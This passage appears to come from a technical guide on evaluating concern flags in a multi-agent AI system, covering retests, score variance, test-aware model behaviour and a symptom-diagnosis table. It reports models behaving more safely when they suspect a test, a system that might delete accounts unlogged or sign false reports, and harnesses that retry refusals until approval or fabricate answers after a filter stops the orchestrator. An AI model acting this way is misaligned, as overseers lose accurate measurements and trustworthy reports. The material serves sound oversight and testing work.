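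Two other gaps matter for concern flags. The system could delete accounts without logging it, so the tester should also count the accounts in the database. An operator could repeat a test until it succeeds and discard the failures. Sabey argues that choosing a favourable seed gains nothing because the system must refuse under every seed. This argument is convincing for fixed code, but a language model may behave differently each time, even with the same seed. The best remedy is for an independent tester to choose the seed and run the attacks. Sabey lists independent testing with a second signature as a future addition.

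### Retesting after a change

Results apply only to the system that produced them. A new model or prompt can change which concerns B raises, so the company should rerun all the planted and clean jobs. A new schema mostly affects recording and display. The scripted flags can test those stages without the real model, but B also has to fill in the new fields, so some runs still need it.

Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Xie and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 20 difficult parliamentary inquiries in two harnesses, using the same prompt in both, which spelled out the chair's duties. The reports left out both of a witness's limitations for 19 of 26 cited claims in one harness and 10 of 32 in the other. With the plain prompt, the reports from the two harnesses were about equally bad.

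Scores can change by chance between runs. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol in its original harness changed its overall score more than switching harnesses did. With 300 planted concerns and a raised rate near 80%, two runs of an unchanged system can easily differ by 6 percentage points. The company should run the old version twice before attributing a drop to the new one. It should also hide some planted concerns from the developers, who might otherwise tune B's prompt to the test.

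### Models that recognise a test

B may behave better if it suspects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it judged a randomly chosen test transcript to be more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies scored highest in its family. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't show that they think about whether they are being tested while they work.

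In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The difference may exist only because the episodes that aroused suspicion were the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, the model suspected a test and guessed that the right answer was to refuse, but went ahead anyway.

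If B responds the same way, the 80% raised rate is too optimistic. The company can make its test jobs harder to recognise by adapting them from real past jobs. It can then ask a model to sort test jobs from real ones, and rewrite any test jobs the model identifies. Stages that ordinary code handles don't have this problem, because the code processes test jobs and real jobs the same way. The manager might behave differently when it suspects a test, so the company should tell managers that tests happen but not when.

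Some doubt will remain, so the company should limit its claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, the company could say that B raised 80% of planted concerns under test conditions, without promising the same rate in real jobs.

### Judging an existing system

Someone who inherits a system can start from its symptoms. A final report that no agent wrote is an easy one to miss. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the harness then produced a final answer by itself.

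| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No flags for months | Subagents don't raise concerns, or the harness discards them | Plant an obvious concern and look for it in the model traffic |
| Flags in the log but not on the manager's screen | The screen shows only the orchestrator's text | Send a scripted flag and capture the screen |
| A refusal followed by an approval of the same list | The harness retries refusals as if they were errors | Search the log for tasks assigned again after a refusal |
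| A completed job with a rejected subtask | The orchestrator sets the job's status, or a conversion loses the rejected state | Compare the job's state with the states of all its subtasks |
| A final report that appears in no model's output | The harness filled in an answer after a crash | Search the model traffic for the report's text |
| Valid signatures on a report that the database contradicts | The text was wrong before signing, or the orchestrator can use the key | Recount from the database, and try to sign a false report from the orchestrator's account |
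| Tampering alarms on many old entries after an update | The new software converts entries before hashing them | Check the original bytes under the old rules |
| Decisions within seconds of a flag's arrival | The manager approves without reading | Plant a serious flag and record whether the manager opens the evidence |
| No lost concerns but little finished work | The harness stops too much, or subagents raise false flags | Run clean tasks and count the stops |
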